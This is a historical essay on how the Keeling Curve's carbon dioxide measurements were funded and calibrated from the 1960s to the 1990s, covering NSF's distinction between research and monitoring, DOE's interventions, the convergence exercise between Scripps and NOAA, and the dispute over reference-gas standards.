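The panel proposed to fund the work through "the U.S. Weather Bureau and its collaborators". The Bureau was a natural choice because it ran the observatory, but the proposal returned the work to an agency that had just dropped research unrelated to forecasting. The committee could recommend decades of measurements but had no money to fund them, and Congress still set the Bureau's budget each year.

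Weart judges that the endorsement secured a bare minimum of funds for the next few years. The panel had asked for several decades of support, but by 1970 severe cuts were again threatening the program.

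## The line between basic research and routine monitoring

The Weather Bureau withdrew its support in 1963 because carbon dioxide had too little to do with forecasting. NSF supported Keeling's group in California with grants for basic research, but in the early 1970s its officials objected that part of the work, the repeated observations, was routine monitoring rather than research. They thought another agency should pay for it. According to the AIP history, they told Keeling bluntly that NSF would not support such work indefinitely.

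Under this rule a program could lose its funding even if reviewers rated it well. Outside reviewers advise NSF on whether a proposal is good science, but NSF's own staff decide whether it is the kind of work the agency should fund. Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports that Keeling found favorable reviews easier to get than steady funding, because the agencies kept changing their priorities and doctrines.

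Some reviewers accepted the label, though. One who grudgingly backed a Keeling proposal in October 1979 wrote that "CO2 monitoring is like motherhood", only apparently more expensive. The reviewer seems to have meant that nobody could decently oppose the measurements, which is a weaker recommendation than expecting them to reveal something new. Weart adds that monitoring reminded scientists of an older, discredited style of climatology that consisted of compiling weather statistics. NSF officials wanted new ideas that leading journals would publish, and another year of measurements showing a rise in carbon dioxide did not seem like a new idea.

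### Nine positions to five

Keeling wrote in his 1998 memoir that NSF applied the same rule to a colleague, Robert Charlson of the University of Washington, who was measuring aerosols, the fine particles suspended in air. NSF judged the measurements repetitive and stopped supporting them. Aerosols reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming from carbon dioxide. Climate scientists still find the size of this offset hard to determine, so a longer series might well have been useful.

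NSF also asked Keeling what share of his own work was routine, and by his account he answered that none of it was. But Weart writes that Keeling never replied to a request to separate the routine work from the research, citing a 2008 article by Ralph Keeling that places the request sometime in the 1970s. The two versions may describe different requests, or the same one remembered differently. Either way, Keeling did not divide the work, and NSF itself declared half of the program routine. In 1973 it cut his staff positions from nine to five.

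Keeling's answer described the work reasonably well, because the technicians who repeatedly compared tanks of reference gas were also producing the evidence that a change of a few tenths of a ppm was real. It was weaker as a negotiating position because it gave NSF nothing to bargain over. If he had offered to hand some of the daily operation to another agency, he might have kept more of the staff who checked the standards, although NSF may not have been open to such a deal.

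NSF explained its position in a letter dated May 17, 1973, to Christian Junge, a leading atmospheric chemist at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany. Because the agency wrote it in the year of the cut, the letter is better evidence of NSF's reasoning than Keeling's recollections 25 years later. It doesn't establish whether half was a fair estimate, and such a round figure looks more like a compromise than a calculation from hours worked.

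NSF had some reason to think another agency could pay. Federal money under the heading "Global Monitoring of Climatic Change" doubled twice between 1971 and 1975, according to Weart, who cites a 1992 work by Hart that drew on House appropriations documents. The increase came in the appropriation that covers NOAA, which took over the observatory in 1973 and started its own carbon dioxide measurements a year later. But this money did not replace the four positions at Scripps, and the group there, which had the longest record and the most trusted standards, had to shrink. Keeling got some help from the new United Nations Environment Programme, and NSF kept awarding him grants for specific research projects.

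### The paper that took three years

The damage appeared first in the laboratory. By Keeling's account, the loss of staff delayed the correction for the carrier-gas effect, the error of about 4 ppm caused by using tanks of carbon dioxide in nitrogen. That in turn delayed his group's main paper on the Mauna Loa record. The journal received the manuscript on February 16, 1973, and the final version on January 27, 1976. The paper added eight years of data, from 1964 to 1971, completing a 14-year series. When it was published, its newest measurement was more than four years old.

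The dates of the laboratory work fit this account. The group's earlier manometer measurements were provisional, and its reduced staff did the exhaustive set only in 1974. They tested gases with roughly 20, 40 and 60 percent oxygen and found that the error grew in proportion to the oxygen.

These tests were research by any definition, since they answered a question about how the instrument worked. But they were useful only because the staff had also done the tedious work of comparing certain laboratory tanks at least 150 times with tanks whose contents they knew from the manometer. Without those repeated comparisons, they could not have applied a correction from a few tanks in California to readings taken years earlier on a mountain in Hawaii. If NSF's line between research and monitoring applied within the laboratory, it separated the correction from the evidence needed to apply it.

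The staff cut may not explain the whole delay. The manuscript reached the journal three months before NSF's letter to Junge, and the correction was still unfinished then. Even the final version gave its tables and most of its graphs on the old scale, for continuity with earlier publications, with formulas for converting them. So the group could perhaps have published in 1973 with a warning that a correction was coming. Keeling seems to have preferred to wait until he knew the size of the error, in keeping with his reputation. With nine people instead of five, he would probably have worked it out sooner.

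### Two discoveries a year

According to Keeling's memoir, a later manager asked him to make two discoveries a year from the Mauna Loa data alone and to set milestones for them. The manager worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory in Tennessee that was handling the department's money for the program.

Accounts differ on who made this demand. Morgan and Keeling (2025), in *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve*, attribute it to an NSF program manager, citing the memoir. But the memoir names Oak Ridge, so this looks like a mistake, even though Keeling's son co-wrote the paper. The Scripps page of lessons names no agency, but it mentions the requirement just after describing how DOE rescued the program, which fits the memoir.

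If the manager worked with DOE money, then NSF, an agency for basic research, was not alone in demanding novelty. DOE had a practical interest in carbon dioxide and was the kind of agency that NSF thought should pay for monitoring. In that case, moving the work to DOE did not free Keeling from having to present a long record as a series of new findings.

The record could not produce two discoveries a year. By the formula for detecting trends, adding a 26th year of data to the first 25 lowers the smallest detectable trend by only about 6 percent. Adding ten years lowers it by about 40 percent, but the manager would have expected 20 discoveries in that time. Of the findings that depended most on the record's length, one came in about 1973 and the next two in 1995 and 1996.

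Restricting the work to Mauna Loa made the target even harder to meet, because researchers often compare stations to find out whether a change at one of them is local. Bacastow's evidence for a real slowdown in the 1960s came partly from the South Pole, and the change in the seasonal cycle was more convincing because it also appeared at Point Barrow. The manager may still have had a sensible reason for the restriction, since an agency paying for one station might want to know what that station contributed.

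Milestones themselves need not have been a problem. A contract could have specified the number of days with usable data, the uncertainty of the reference gases or the date for releasing the year's results. Keeling's group could have planned for these, and a manager could have checked them.

### The case for excluding monitoring

NSF's rule responded to a real budget problem. Suppose a research fund has $10 million a year and spends it on three-year projects that each cost $200,000 a year. It can support 50 projects at once and start about 17 new ones each year. If it also takes on one permanent record every year, at the same annual cost, the number of projects it can support falls by one each year.

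| Years after the change | Permanent records | Left for other projects | New projects per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 million | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | $8 million | 13 |
| 25 | 25 | $5 million | 8 |
| 40 | 40 | $2 million | 3 |

If the fund accepts a record every year, it has no money left for new work after 50 years. No single decision looks expensive, because each record takes only 2 percent of the budget. A reviewer comparing a record with a new project sees that each will cost $600,000 over the next three years. Over 30 years, however, the record costs $6 million, as much as ten three-year projects. To accept a record every year and still start 17 projects, the fund would need its budget to grow by $200,000 a year, on top of inflation.

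This gives program officers a reason to turn down work that reviewers like. Reviewers judge one proposal at a time, while officers have to consider what happens if the agency keeps funding such work. Young scientists with new ideas would bear much of the burden, and they have no existing program to defend.

The officers could also doubt that the average record would be as useful as Keeling's, which is an exceptional success. Lindenmayer and Likens (2010), who strongly favor long-term measurements, describe in *The science and application of ecological monitoring* a long history of badly planned programs that were ineffective or failed completely. For instance, nearly half of more than 55 monitoring programs on New Zealand's tussock grasslands never reported their results.

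In *Monitoring for conservation*, Nichols and Williams (2006) propose a stricter test than general usefulness. They want monitoring to help decide between competing hypotheses, as a good experiment does, by comparing observations with different models' predictions. A record that would look much the same whichever hypothesis was true would fail this test, however carefully its operators maintained it.

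The fund would not have to exclude every record, though. It could reserve 10 percent of its money for permanent records, enough to pay for five, and accept a sixth only when it closed one of the others. Or it could accept one every five years, in which case the records would take 20 percent of the budget after 50 years. Under either policy, long records would compete with one another, and nobody would have to decide how much of Keeling's work was routine. The case for excluding them also depends on some other agency taking the records the fund refuses. If none does, the measurements stop and the fund saves $200,000 a year.

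### Replies from scientists who monitor

*Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (Butler, 2008) quotes Ralph Keeling's complaint about a "prejudice against science that is not directly aimed at hypothesis testing". The geologist Euan Nisbet had made a similar complaint a few months earlier in *Earth monitoring* (Nisbet, 2007), where he called monitoring "science's Cinderella, unloved and poorly paid" and argued that it is easier to get a large sum for a single project than small sums for decades of measurements.

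Nisbet's examples show what can be lost. Scientists found the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica through careful measurements from the ground, while satellites at first missed it. An important series of carbon isotope measurements at Cape Rama, on the Indian coast, ended after budget cuts in Australia. Nisbet suggests that the sharp changes in carbon dioxide uptake after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo might have looked very different to scientists if they had had only 15 years of earlier data instead of 30.

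This is a good argument for funding monitoring but a weaker one against NSF's rule. Nisbet wants many governments to commit more permanently to the WMO's monitoring network. Long records would then have their own budget and would not compete for research grants, which is roughly what NSF wanted. The rule did harm largely because NSF applied it before anyone had made such a commitment to the Scripps program.

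In *Who needs environmental monitoring?* (2007), the environmental scientists Lovett, Burns and colleagues answered the charges of poor value more directly, by comparing the cost of monitoring with the cost of the policies it serves. The main US programs tracking acid rain and its effects on lakes and streams cost about $11 million a year, less than 0.4 percent of the estimated $3 billion that industry would spend each year to comply with the 1990 acid rain rules and less than 0.01 percent of the estimated benefits.

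These ratios are a strong argument for the government as a whole, or the agency that enforces the rules, to pay for monitoring, but they don't show that NSF should. A research fund gets none of the $122 billion in yearly benefits, and a project it gives up to support a record might also have been valuable.

The history of Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire, is a better argument against classifying projects as research or monitoring at the start. Scientists began measuring the chemistry of its rain and streams in 1963, as part of basic research on how a forest works. The sulfate measurements later helped persuade scientists and officials that cutting sulfur emissions would reduce acid rain. Nobody could have reliably classified the project in 1963, because the same measurements were used first for research and later for policy. In a 2007 paper partly funded by NSF, Lovett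 and colleagues conclude that the agency should give credit in its reviews for keeping a long dataset going.

One of their coauthors, Gene Likens, had helped to start the Hubbard Brook work and also wrote with the ecologist David Lindenmayer about how to run such programs, so the two sets of recommendations are not independent. In *Adaptive Monitoring*, Lindenmayer and Likens (2009) propose that a program begin with questions it can answer, a statistical design and a model of the system, and then revise its questions as results come in. In their 2010 review, they call this question-driven monitoring and contrast it with mandated monitoring, which a law or government order requires, and passive monitoring, which has no purpose beyond curiosity.

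Mauna Loa mostly fits the question-driven type. In February 1956 Keeling told Wexler that he wanted to understand what controlled the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Revelle and Suess wanted to know how much of the gas the ocean would take up. The record continued to test a prediction after those first years. Scripps notes that it closely fits the simple assumption that 57 percent of fossil-fuel emissions stay in the air. Researchers chose that percentage to match the two ends of the record, but the part in between fits as well, rising slowly at first and faster later. Each new year of data therefore tests whether the oceans and forests are still absorbing their usual share.

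NSF could have used this approach to support the program without paying for routine monitoring as such, but the program would still have faced pressure at every renewal. The original questions had good answers by the early 1960s, and nobody in 1956 had planned to look for a longer growing season in the north. A funder who insisted on a strong, specific question each time might have ended the record before it was long enough to show that change, one of its more surprising results.

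Revising a program can also harm its data, because the record fills with level shifts if each new question brings a new method. In a reply to the proposal for adaptive monitoring, Haughland and colleagues (2010) defended standardized long-term systems, whose comparable data can answer today's questions and provide a basis for later ones. Lovett and colleagues offer a workable compromise that would let the questions and technology change but protect a small core of measurements. Whenever a method had to change, the old and new methods would run together for a long period.

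Ralph Keeling and the geochemist Eric Sundquist went further, concluding that separating research from "routine" measurements is "not very useful" in long-term monitoring of the earth. The carrier-gas correction supports their view, because only the people who knew the tanks best were able to find what was wrong with them. A technician instructed to record the analyzer's output, with no time for anything else, would have produced a steady record about 4 ppm too low.

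NOAA, an agency with an operating mission, produces measurements that agree closely with those from Scripps, so a record can be accurate without university research grants. But NOAA also employs scientists who study the measurements and improve the reference gases, and it got good data while keeping them involved in the routine work. Monitoring can therefore move to another agency, as long as the research needed to keep it accurate moves too.

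### Long-term grants within NSF

In 1980, NSF set up the Long Term Ecological Research network (LTER) to support long records in ecology. It funds a limited number of sites, including Hubbard Brook, through six-year grants. To renew a grant, a site's scientists have to show what they have learned from their data and propose further research, and NSF can put a weak site on probation or drop it. This arrangement limits NSF's total commitment without requiring sites to separate their measurements from their research.

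A smaller program, Long Term Research in Environmental Biology (LTREB), supports individual scientists or small teams. Applicants must already have several years of data and a plan for the next decade. NSF funds five years and may fund five more. Requiring existing data screens out records that nobody has yet sustained, but it leaves someone else to fund the first years, when a record's value is hardest to demonstrate.

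The LTER network's website lists a strategic plan for 2026–2035, but its sites still depend on funding renewals. Scientists outside these programs have a harder time. According to an article from the American Fisheries Society, many university researchers struggle to get continued funding for what some people dismiss as "mere monitoring".

The carbon dioxide record fits poorly into either program, because LTER is organized around ecosystems at particular sites and LTREB around biology. More generally, according to Morgan and Keeling, agencies tend to divide environmental research by region and discipline, so few sponsors accept responsibility for measurements of the earth as a whole. In the 1970s, program officers at NSF and NOAA worked together to move the measurements to NOAA, according to the guide to Keeling's papers at the Online Archive of California. NSF still funded Scripps from time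 to time afterward but eventually stopped, as reported in Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*.

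## The attempt to put one agency in charge, 1977–1995

In the late 1970s at least four federal agencies were paying for carbon dioxide measurements: NSF, NOAA, DOE and the US Geological Survey. None was responsible for the whole subject, so each could hope that another would take it over. An obvious remedy was to name a lead agency to take charge of it. Yet Scripps Institution of Oceanography dates the most serious threat to Keeling's program to the early 1980s, when NSF, NOAA and DOE were working together to bring all the measurements under NOAA.

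Better coordination among his sponsors hurt Keeling because it left him fewer places to seek funding. While they acted separately, if one refused a request, he could take it to another. Once they agreed that NOAA was responsible, NSF and DOE had a respectable reason to turn him down. NOAA already had its own analyzer on Mauna Loa and did not need Keeling's.

### The plan to phase out Keeling's work

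Keeling's 1998 memoir cites a note from a 1977 meeting at NSF about phasing out his work. A phase-out would have settled NSF's objection to routine monitoring. When NSF cut his staff in 1973, no other agency was ready to pay for the work it dropped. By 1977, however, NOAA had been measuring carbon dioxide for three years, and new money was coming from the government's energy side.

David Slade, a manager at the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of DOE in 1977, was responsible for much of that money. According to AIP, hardly any other manager in government considered the greenhouse effect so serious for the energy industries. Slade created a study group under Alvin Weinberg, a veteran administrator and advocate of nuclear power, then set up an Office of Carbon Dioxide Research. With scientists around the country, he drafted a program that would raise yearly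 spending on the greenhouse effect more than tenfold, to $20 or $30 million. A worldwide network for monitoring carbon dioxide accounted for only about $200,000 of this.

According to Keeling, DOE money was to support a NOAA network of 20 stations. Congress strengthened NOAA's position in 1978 by creating a National Climate Program Office and giving NOAA, not DOE, responsibility for it. According to Weart, NOAA soon added ten stations where people collected air in flasks. The two figures could both be right if Keeling's 20 included existing stations.

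In 1979 NSF gave Keeling another grant on condition that he not apply again. *Scripps Reference Gas Calibrating System for Carbon Dioxide in Nitrogen Standards* (Bacastow, Keeling and colleagues, 1983), a technical report by his own group, acknowledges an NSF grant whose number matches the proposal reviewed in October 1979, the one that drew the remark about motherhood. It also acknowledges a DOE contract. This fits Keeling's story of one agency ending its funding and another starting, but it can't confirm NSF's condition.

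Some officials also wanted to continue the measurements without Keeling. Revelle, who admired his work, later called him "a peculiar guy" who "wants to measure CO2 in his belly", and Weart reports that others found him a demanding know-it-all. Weart's evidence for the mood inside the agencies includes interviews with Keeling and confidential communications, so outsiders can't easily check it. But even an official who liked Keeling could have supported the plan, preferring to pay for ten new stations rather than for a second analyzer at an old one.

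### The rescue in January 1981

At the start of 1981, Keeling seemed to have run out of sponsors. NSF had decided to stop paying for the measurements it considered routine, and NOAA was preparing to run the monitoring its own way. Scripps's director, William Nierenberg, appealed personally to Edward Frieman, DOE's director of energy research and Slade's superior. At a meeting that January, Slade agreed that DOE would take over the cost. Slade and his colleagues then negotiated with NOAA, and Keeling kept control of the Mauna Loa measurements and the reference gases.

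DOE was now supporting both Keeling and NOAA, although its money had been meant to help NOAA build a network that would make Keeling unnecessary. Slade may not have seen a conflict. Slade's office was the only one at any agency that had shown an interest in leading the work, and DOE would have had a stronger claim to lead it with a program that included the best-known record than with one that only financed NOAA.

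The rescue was vulnerable because it rested on an understanding among a few senior people, and Slade, who had to carry it out, was already in trouble. His budget had doubled three times between 1977 and 1980, but then the increases stopped. His maneuvers had made him unpopular in other agencies, and scientists complained about the paperwork. One of his staff members remarked that "if anything has been meetinged to death it's CO2". The geochemist Wallace Broecker, who had urged the energy agency to study carbon dioxide in 1976, wrote to a senator in 1980 that requests took far too long to travel from scientists to the agency and back.

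### DOE under Reagan

Ronald Reagan became president in the same month as the meeting. The new energy secretary, James Edwards, said global warming was not a real problem, and the department's leadership announced that it would end all DOE funding for monitoring carbon dioxide. Within months, the new leadership had removed Slade and forced out Frieman, the two officials behind Keeling's rescue.

Representative Al Gore responded with a congressional hearing in 1981, at which Revelle and the climatologist Stephen Schneider testified. The hearing and that year's press coverage embarrassed the administration, which spared DOE's carbon dioxide monitoring but not the rest of Slade's research program on the greenhouse effect. Monitoring may have been easier to save because it was cheap and because a legislator could explain to reporters what canceling it would mean.

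The hearing protected a line in DOE's budget, but not necessarily Keeling's share of it. According to the memoir, Slade's successor refused to support Keeling. In Weart's account, DOE managers spent months trying to persuade NOAA to take over Keeling's work, but NOAA was short of money too. Under the eventual compromise, NOAA administered some of the activities and DOE kept paying. Both accounts can be true if the successor first refused, then gave way when NOAA could not afford to take over. The DOE contract in the 1983 technical report shows that some money reached Scripps.

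In 1982 Keeling's group received an unexpected grant from the Electric Power Research Institute, which was funded by American electricity companies. The institute's leaders had decided that they needed to understand the greenhouse effect better. Many of its members burned coal, so the institute had an interest in the issue, but it wasn't bound by any agreement among federal agencies about who was responsible for carbon dioxide. A university group could accept this kind of outside support more easily than a government laboratory could. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography, the freedom to draw money from many sources helps protect such a group when policy changes.

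DOE remained the chief supporter of the daily measurements through the 1980s, and its terms included the demand for two discoveries a year. According to Keeling's memoir, the program was rescued again while James Watkins, a retired admiral, was energy secretary, from 1989 to 1993. Frieman was by then director of Scripps, which may have helped. In 1994 DOE changed direction again. *Charles David Keeling Papers*, UC San Diego's guide to his files, credits the department with stabilizing his program in the early 1980s. That description is generous, because although DOE kept the program going, its support depended on a few sympathetic officials staying in office. The files include a series on contracts and grants, which would be the best place to check the memoir's account of the 1977 note and the later negotiations.

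### The convergence exercise

From 1982 to 1984, the agencies required the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and NOAA to bring their carbon dioxide results into agreement. The agencies called this convergence. Scripps lists the "mandated convergence" among the "occasionally bizarre requirements" it had to meet.

Putting one agency in charge had some logic. Two groups that measure the same air should get the same result, and if they don't, at least one of them has made an error. A manager could reasonably fund both until they had found the cause of any disagreement, then keep the program that cost less or covered more places.

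Under this arrangement, however, the Scripps program had a purpose only as long as the two sets of data disagreed. If its scientists found the cause of the difference, they would also remove the agencies' reason for paying them. Nothing suggests that either group delayed the work, but a funder should not set up a comparison in which the people who know the instruments best will lose their jobs if they explain the difference.

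The requirement could also have made agreement less informative. Two groups that know their results are supposed to match are likely to look hardest for errors that would close the gap, and to stop looking once it has closed. They may also adopt each other's procedures, in which case their results agree partly because they share a method, and an error in that method affects both. Comparing the two series is most useful when each group corrects its data independently and then checks whether the gap has narrowed.

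*Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide at Mauna Loa Observatory* (Komhyr, Harris and colleagues, 1989), NOAA's account of its measurements, gives the best evidence of how closely the two records agreed. The mean difference between their monthly averages for 1974–1985 was 0.15 ppm, with a standard deviation of 0.18 ppm. Komhyr's team searched NOAA's measurements, calibrations and data processing for the cause and found no unusual errors.

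This was close agreement for two separate instruments, but the remaining difference was too persistent to be chance. If each month's error were independent, about 140 months of comparisons would fix the mean difference to within roughly 0.015 ppm. Even if errors in consecutive months had a strong correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty would be about 0.05 ppm, a third of the observed difference. The two programs differed systematically in some way, and in 1989, five years after the convergence exercise ended, NOAA still didn't know how.

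The exercise was also too short to establish that the records would keep agreeing. If the scatter of 0.18 ppm represents the noise in the comparison, with a correlation of 0.5 from month to month, the trend formula of Weatherhead and colleagues implies that a two-year comparison would reliably detect a drift between the records only if it exceeded about 0.36 ppm a year, a quarter of the yearly rise in carbon dioxide. After ten years, the limit falls to about 0.03 ppm a year. Scripps and NOAA already had eight years of parallel data when the exercise began, so they could detect much smaller drifts than two years of data would allow. But they had those data because both programs had kept running, and the parallel record would have ended once the agencies declared success and closed one.

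### A tenth of a ppm or a tenth of a percent

The comparison on Mauna Loa did not cover another of Keeling's jobs, maintaining the world's reference gases. The WMO had provisionally adopted the Scripps gases in 1976. It wanted to replace them with mixtures of carbon dioxide in air, which would avoid the carrier-gas error of mixtures in nitrogen.

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the federal agency for measurement standards, seemed a natural successor to Keeling's laboratory. It prepared and certified reference gases as part of its regular work, and it did not depend on one professor's grants. Its method was also independent of the manometer that Keeling's laboratory relied on. NBS made its primary standards by weighing the ingredients and calculated the concentration from the masses.

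In an early test in June 1980, Ernest Hughes of NBS brought three tanks to California, where Keeling's group analyzed them. Bacastow, Keeling and colleagues reported in *Scripps Reference Gas Calibrating System for Carbon Dioxide in Air Standards* (1983) that the NBS values were on average only 0.09 ppm higher than the Scripps values. Officials had good reason to think that NBS might be able to supply the world year after year, though three tanks were too few to show that it could.

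But the WMO's experts wanted an accuracy of 0.1 ppm, while NBS aimed at 0.1 percent, which was about 0.34 ppm at the concentrations of the mid-1980s. If one station used a tank at the top of the NBS range and another used a tank at the bottom, equal amounts of carbon dioxide would appear to differ by almost 0.7 ppm, or half a year's rise. That error was large compared with the differences scientists wanted to study.

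NOAA, which had no obvious reason to favor Scripps, also found errors in the NBS standards. The three tanks it analyzed were off by an average of 0.25 ppm, according to its technical memo *NOAA/GMCC calibrations of CO2-in-air reference gases*. For 23 tanks that both Scripps and NOAA had calibrated, the average difference was only 0.03 ppm. The NBS tanks were therefore within the Bureau's own target on average but well outside the WMO's.

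This evidence is weaker than it looks because NOAA's scale was not fully independent. NOAA's *Preparation and Stability of Standard Reference Air Mixtures* explains that its staff compared their secondary standards with Keeling's about every three years. An error in the Scripps standards could therefore have passed into NOAA's without causing the two laboratories to disagree. The tests showed that the NBS gases did not match the scale everyone was using, but they could not prove that the scale was right. However, matching the existing scale mattered more than accuracy for keeping new measurements comparable with earlier ones.

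According to Keeling's memoir, the NBS standards failed reviews by the WMO's experts in 1985 and 1987. In 1985 the experts adopted a new Scripps calibration as the WMO's official scale, according to *Scripps Reference Gas Calibration System for Carbon Dioxide-in-Air Standards* (Keeling, Guenther and Moss, 1986). The memoir mistakenly places the 1985 meeting at NBS headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The titles of the WMO's reports, listed by NOAA, place the November 1985 meeting at Lake Arrowhead, California, and only the June 1987 meeting in Gaithersburg.

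NBS had paid for that calibration under a contract, begun in January 1983, for Scripps to maintain the primary reference gases. The agency that might have replaced Keeling's laboratory had become another of its sponsors. This made sense as a temporary arrangement, because the stations needed calibrated tanks while NBS improved its own. It also meant that NBS could not easily take over the job until its standards passed.

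### Errors in the Scripps standards

Keeling's laboratory had calibration troubles of its own. On October 30, 1980, staff found that a chemical trap meant to remove carbon dioxide and water vapor from the light path of the laboratory's infrared analyzer no longer worked. The people who maintained the analyzer thought that nobody had refilled the trap for six years. The correction was about 0.11 ppm at atmospheric concentrations, slightly more than the margin the WMO's experts wanted to allow.

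The manometer caused a larger problem. Its mercury was contaminated during the 1983 calibration. Keeling's group took the instrument apart in November 1984, cleaned it and replaced the mercury, then remeasured the same 23 tanks in 1985. Every tank gave a higher result than before. The shift was about 0.17 percent, or more than 0.5 ppm at 340 ppm, which exceeded even the tolerance NBS had set for itself.

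Keeling and his coauthors assumed that the manometer had changed and that the gases had on average stayed the same. They adjusted their value for the volume of one of the manometer's chambers until the 1983 and 1985 results matched. Other evidence supported this choice. The infrared analyzer showed almost no change in how the tanks compared with the laboratory's other standards, and a separate set of tanks stayed within 0.10 ppm of its long-term values in every year from 1973 to 1985. It was also unlikely that 23 tanks had all gained carbon dioxide in nearly the same proportion.

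But the adjustment used the tanks to correct the instrument that was supposed to check them. The group acknowledged that it still had to remeasure the volume directly. A good set of standards prepared by weighing would have been useful here, because a fault in Keeling's mercury manometer could not have affected them. The experts were probably right to reject NBS as a replacement, but the quarrel over who should be in charge made the case for a second, independent scale seem weaker than it was.

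The contaminated mercury also delayed the change to standards made with air. Scripps had planned to switch entirely after 1983, but it postponed the move and kept both systems. In 1986 Keeling's group wrote that it could not maintain two sets of primary standards indefinitely, but it advised keeping both for at least two more years because it did not yet know how well gases would keep in the newer aluminum tanks.

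### Allies abroad and the transfer to NOAA

Scientists in other countries had a stake in Keeling's funding because they relied on his laboratory's reference gases. In 1978 the laboratory created a separate level of standards to serve other WMO members. An analyst who had calibrated years of data against Scripps tanks would need Scripps, or a laboratory that could reproduce its scale, to keep later data comparable. If the Americans closed Keeling's laboratory, a foreign station's record could lose some of its value, and the scientists there would have no say in the decision.

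These scientists could also compare results and set requirements at a long series of international meetings on carbon dioxide measurement, held under the WMO. Keeling organized the first, at La Jolla in the mid-1970s, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry. A requirement of 0.1 ppm favored the laboratory that took the most care over its standards. Keeling was therefore an insider, and the panel that chose him may not have been impartial, although the size of the NBS error suggests that it had technical grounds for its choice.

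The WMO had little money to give Keeling, but its backing made him harder to drop. An official could argue that NOAA's analyzer made Keeling's redundant, and closer agreement between the two would have strengthened that argument, but it would not have provided a replacement for the reference gases. Weart credits the combined support of DOE and the WMO with allowing Keeling to return to NSF for money from time to time. The available evidence does not show how often a letter or a vote from abroad changed a particular decision in Washington.

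An attempt in 1984–1985 to circulate the same tanks among national laboratories failed because two tanks leaked. After another comparison in 1986, the experts asked NOAA in 1987 to coordinate future ones. They also told laboratories to report whose concentration scale they used, such as Scripps's or NBS's. NOAA already had a network of stations and years of practice with reference gases in air, and in 1995 the WMO gave it responsibility for the world scale.

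NOAA also adopted Keeling's approach to measurement. Scripps first calibrated a new set of 15 primary standards, and NOAA then took over with its own manometer (Zhao and Tans, 2006, *Estimating uncertainty of the WMO mole fraction scale for carbon dioxide*). NOAA's first full set of measurements ran from September 1996 to February 1997. The staff analyzed each tank at least three times, for a total of 65 determinations, and each calibration took about four hours, according to *Carbon Dioxide Standards and Reference Gas Calibrations*. Zhao and Tans estimated the uncertainty of the resulting scale at 0.069 ppm, which met the target that NBS had missed.

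Scripps kept its own standards for its own data, but the two institutions did not reconcile their scales when responsibility was transferred. NSF later supported a joint project to do so, and the award's description on Grantome, a database of research grants, shows that this work was still outstanding. In the meantime, scientists who combined data from the two programs had to allow for a possible difference between the scales.

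Hall, Crotwell and colleagues later reported evidence, in *One-step Preparation of Gravimetric CO2-in-air Standards*, that NOAA's manometer was biased too, making its scale about 0.04 percent too low, or 0.16 ppm at 400 ppm. To investigate, they prepared standards by weighing, the general method NBS used in the 1980s. Putting one agency in charge gave users a single scale, but NOAA still needed a different method to check it.

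### NOAA's case for one program

NOAA could make a good argument for taking over all carbon dioxide monitoring. By the mid-1970s it was running continuous analyzers at Point Barrow, Mauna Loa, American Samoa and the South Pole, so it could compare carbon dioxide across latitudes using instruments and methods it controlled. Each new flask station provided data on air that scientists had not sampled before, while a second analyzer on Mauna Loa mostly confirmed the first one's measurements.

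According to the available figures, the global network in Slade's plan would have cost about as much each year as Keeling's program alone. The figures may cover different things, and neither includes everything that the observatory and the university provided. But an official comparing them could easily conclude that the government had to choose between a worldwide network and one man's program.

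Relying on one man was also a risk. Keeling was 52 in January 1981, and his group depended on his judgment, his contacts and his willingness to fight for money, whereas NOAA could hire a new program leader without closing the program. NOAA's later growth supports this part of its case. It added aircraft and tall towers in 1992 to sample air above and across continents. By the mid-2000s, according to NOAA's *Carbon Monitoring*, it had five main observatories and more than 60 partners collecting weekly flask samples. Scripps could not have built a system of that size with grants from reluctant agencies.

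None of this required closing the Scripps program, however. The sums were tiny compared with DOE's multibillion-dollar research budget, and the government eventually paid for both programs. The argument for a single program is strongest when money for monitoring is fixed, but here it was fixed mainly because each agency wanted another one to pay.

### Keeling's case for two

Keeling argued that nobody could guarantee NOAA's program against problems, and that carbon dioxide was important enough to justify two parallel sets of measurements at one site. He was defending his own livelihood, but what happened next partly supported his argument. Completing the transfer in 1981 would have put the entire record under NOAA just as the Reagan administration was cutting the agency's environmental research. DOE then spent months trying to hand over Keeling's work and found that NOAA could not afford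 it.

A second program can make a gap in the record much less likely. Suppose each program has a 5 percent chance each year that a funding failure stops its measurements for that year. Over 40 years, a single program has an 87 percent chance of at least one such gap. If two programs fail independently, the chance of at least one year without measurements from either is below 10 percent. The real benefit was smaller because, although the two programs had different sponsors, both depended on Congress and on the same observatory, and a general budget cut could affect both.

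A second program also helps to catch mistakes. A single group can get some of this protection by running two instruments, as NOAA does with its flasks and analyzer, and this would probably cost less than a separate university program. But people in the same laboratory tend to share assumptions about calibration, data selection and what counts as an error. An entire laboratory can overlook a fault for years, as Scripps did with its exhausted trap.

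The two programs on Mauna Loa were only partly independent. Both used the observatory's power and staff, and until 1995 NOAA checked its reference gases against Keeling's. John Chin and Lee Waterman, who were coauthors of Keeling's main paper in 1976, were also coauthors of NOAA's 1989 account of its own measurements. Comparing the two series could reveal a leak, a faulty detector or a data-processing mistake, but it could not reliably reveal a drift in the reference gases that both groups relied on.

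For about 20 years, the government paid for two sets of measurements but only one fully developed calibration scale. If the duplication was meant to protect against error as well as loss of funding, some of the money might have been better spent on a second scale. The 1995 transfer improved matters almost by accident, because NOAA built its own manometer while Scripps kept using its own standards.

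### Whether NOAA's series would have sufficed

If Scripps had stopped measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in 1981, the graph would have continued with little visible change. NOAA had monthly data from May 1974, so the two series overlapped by almost seven years. Given the scatter that Komhyr and colleagues found, and a pessimistic allowance for correlation from month to month, analysts could have determined the average difference between the series to within about 0.06 ppm. That was precise enough to join NOAA's data to Keeling's without a noticeable shift in level.

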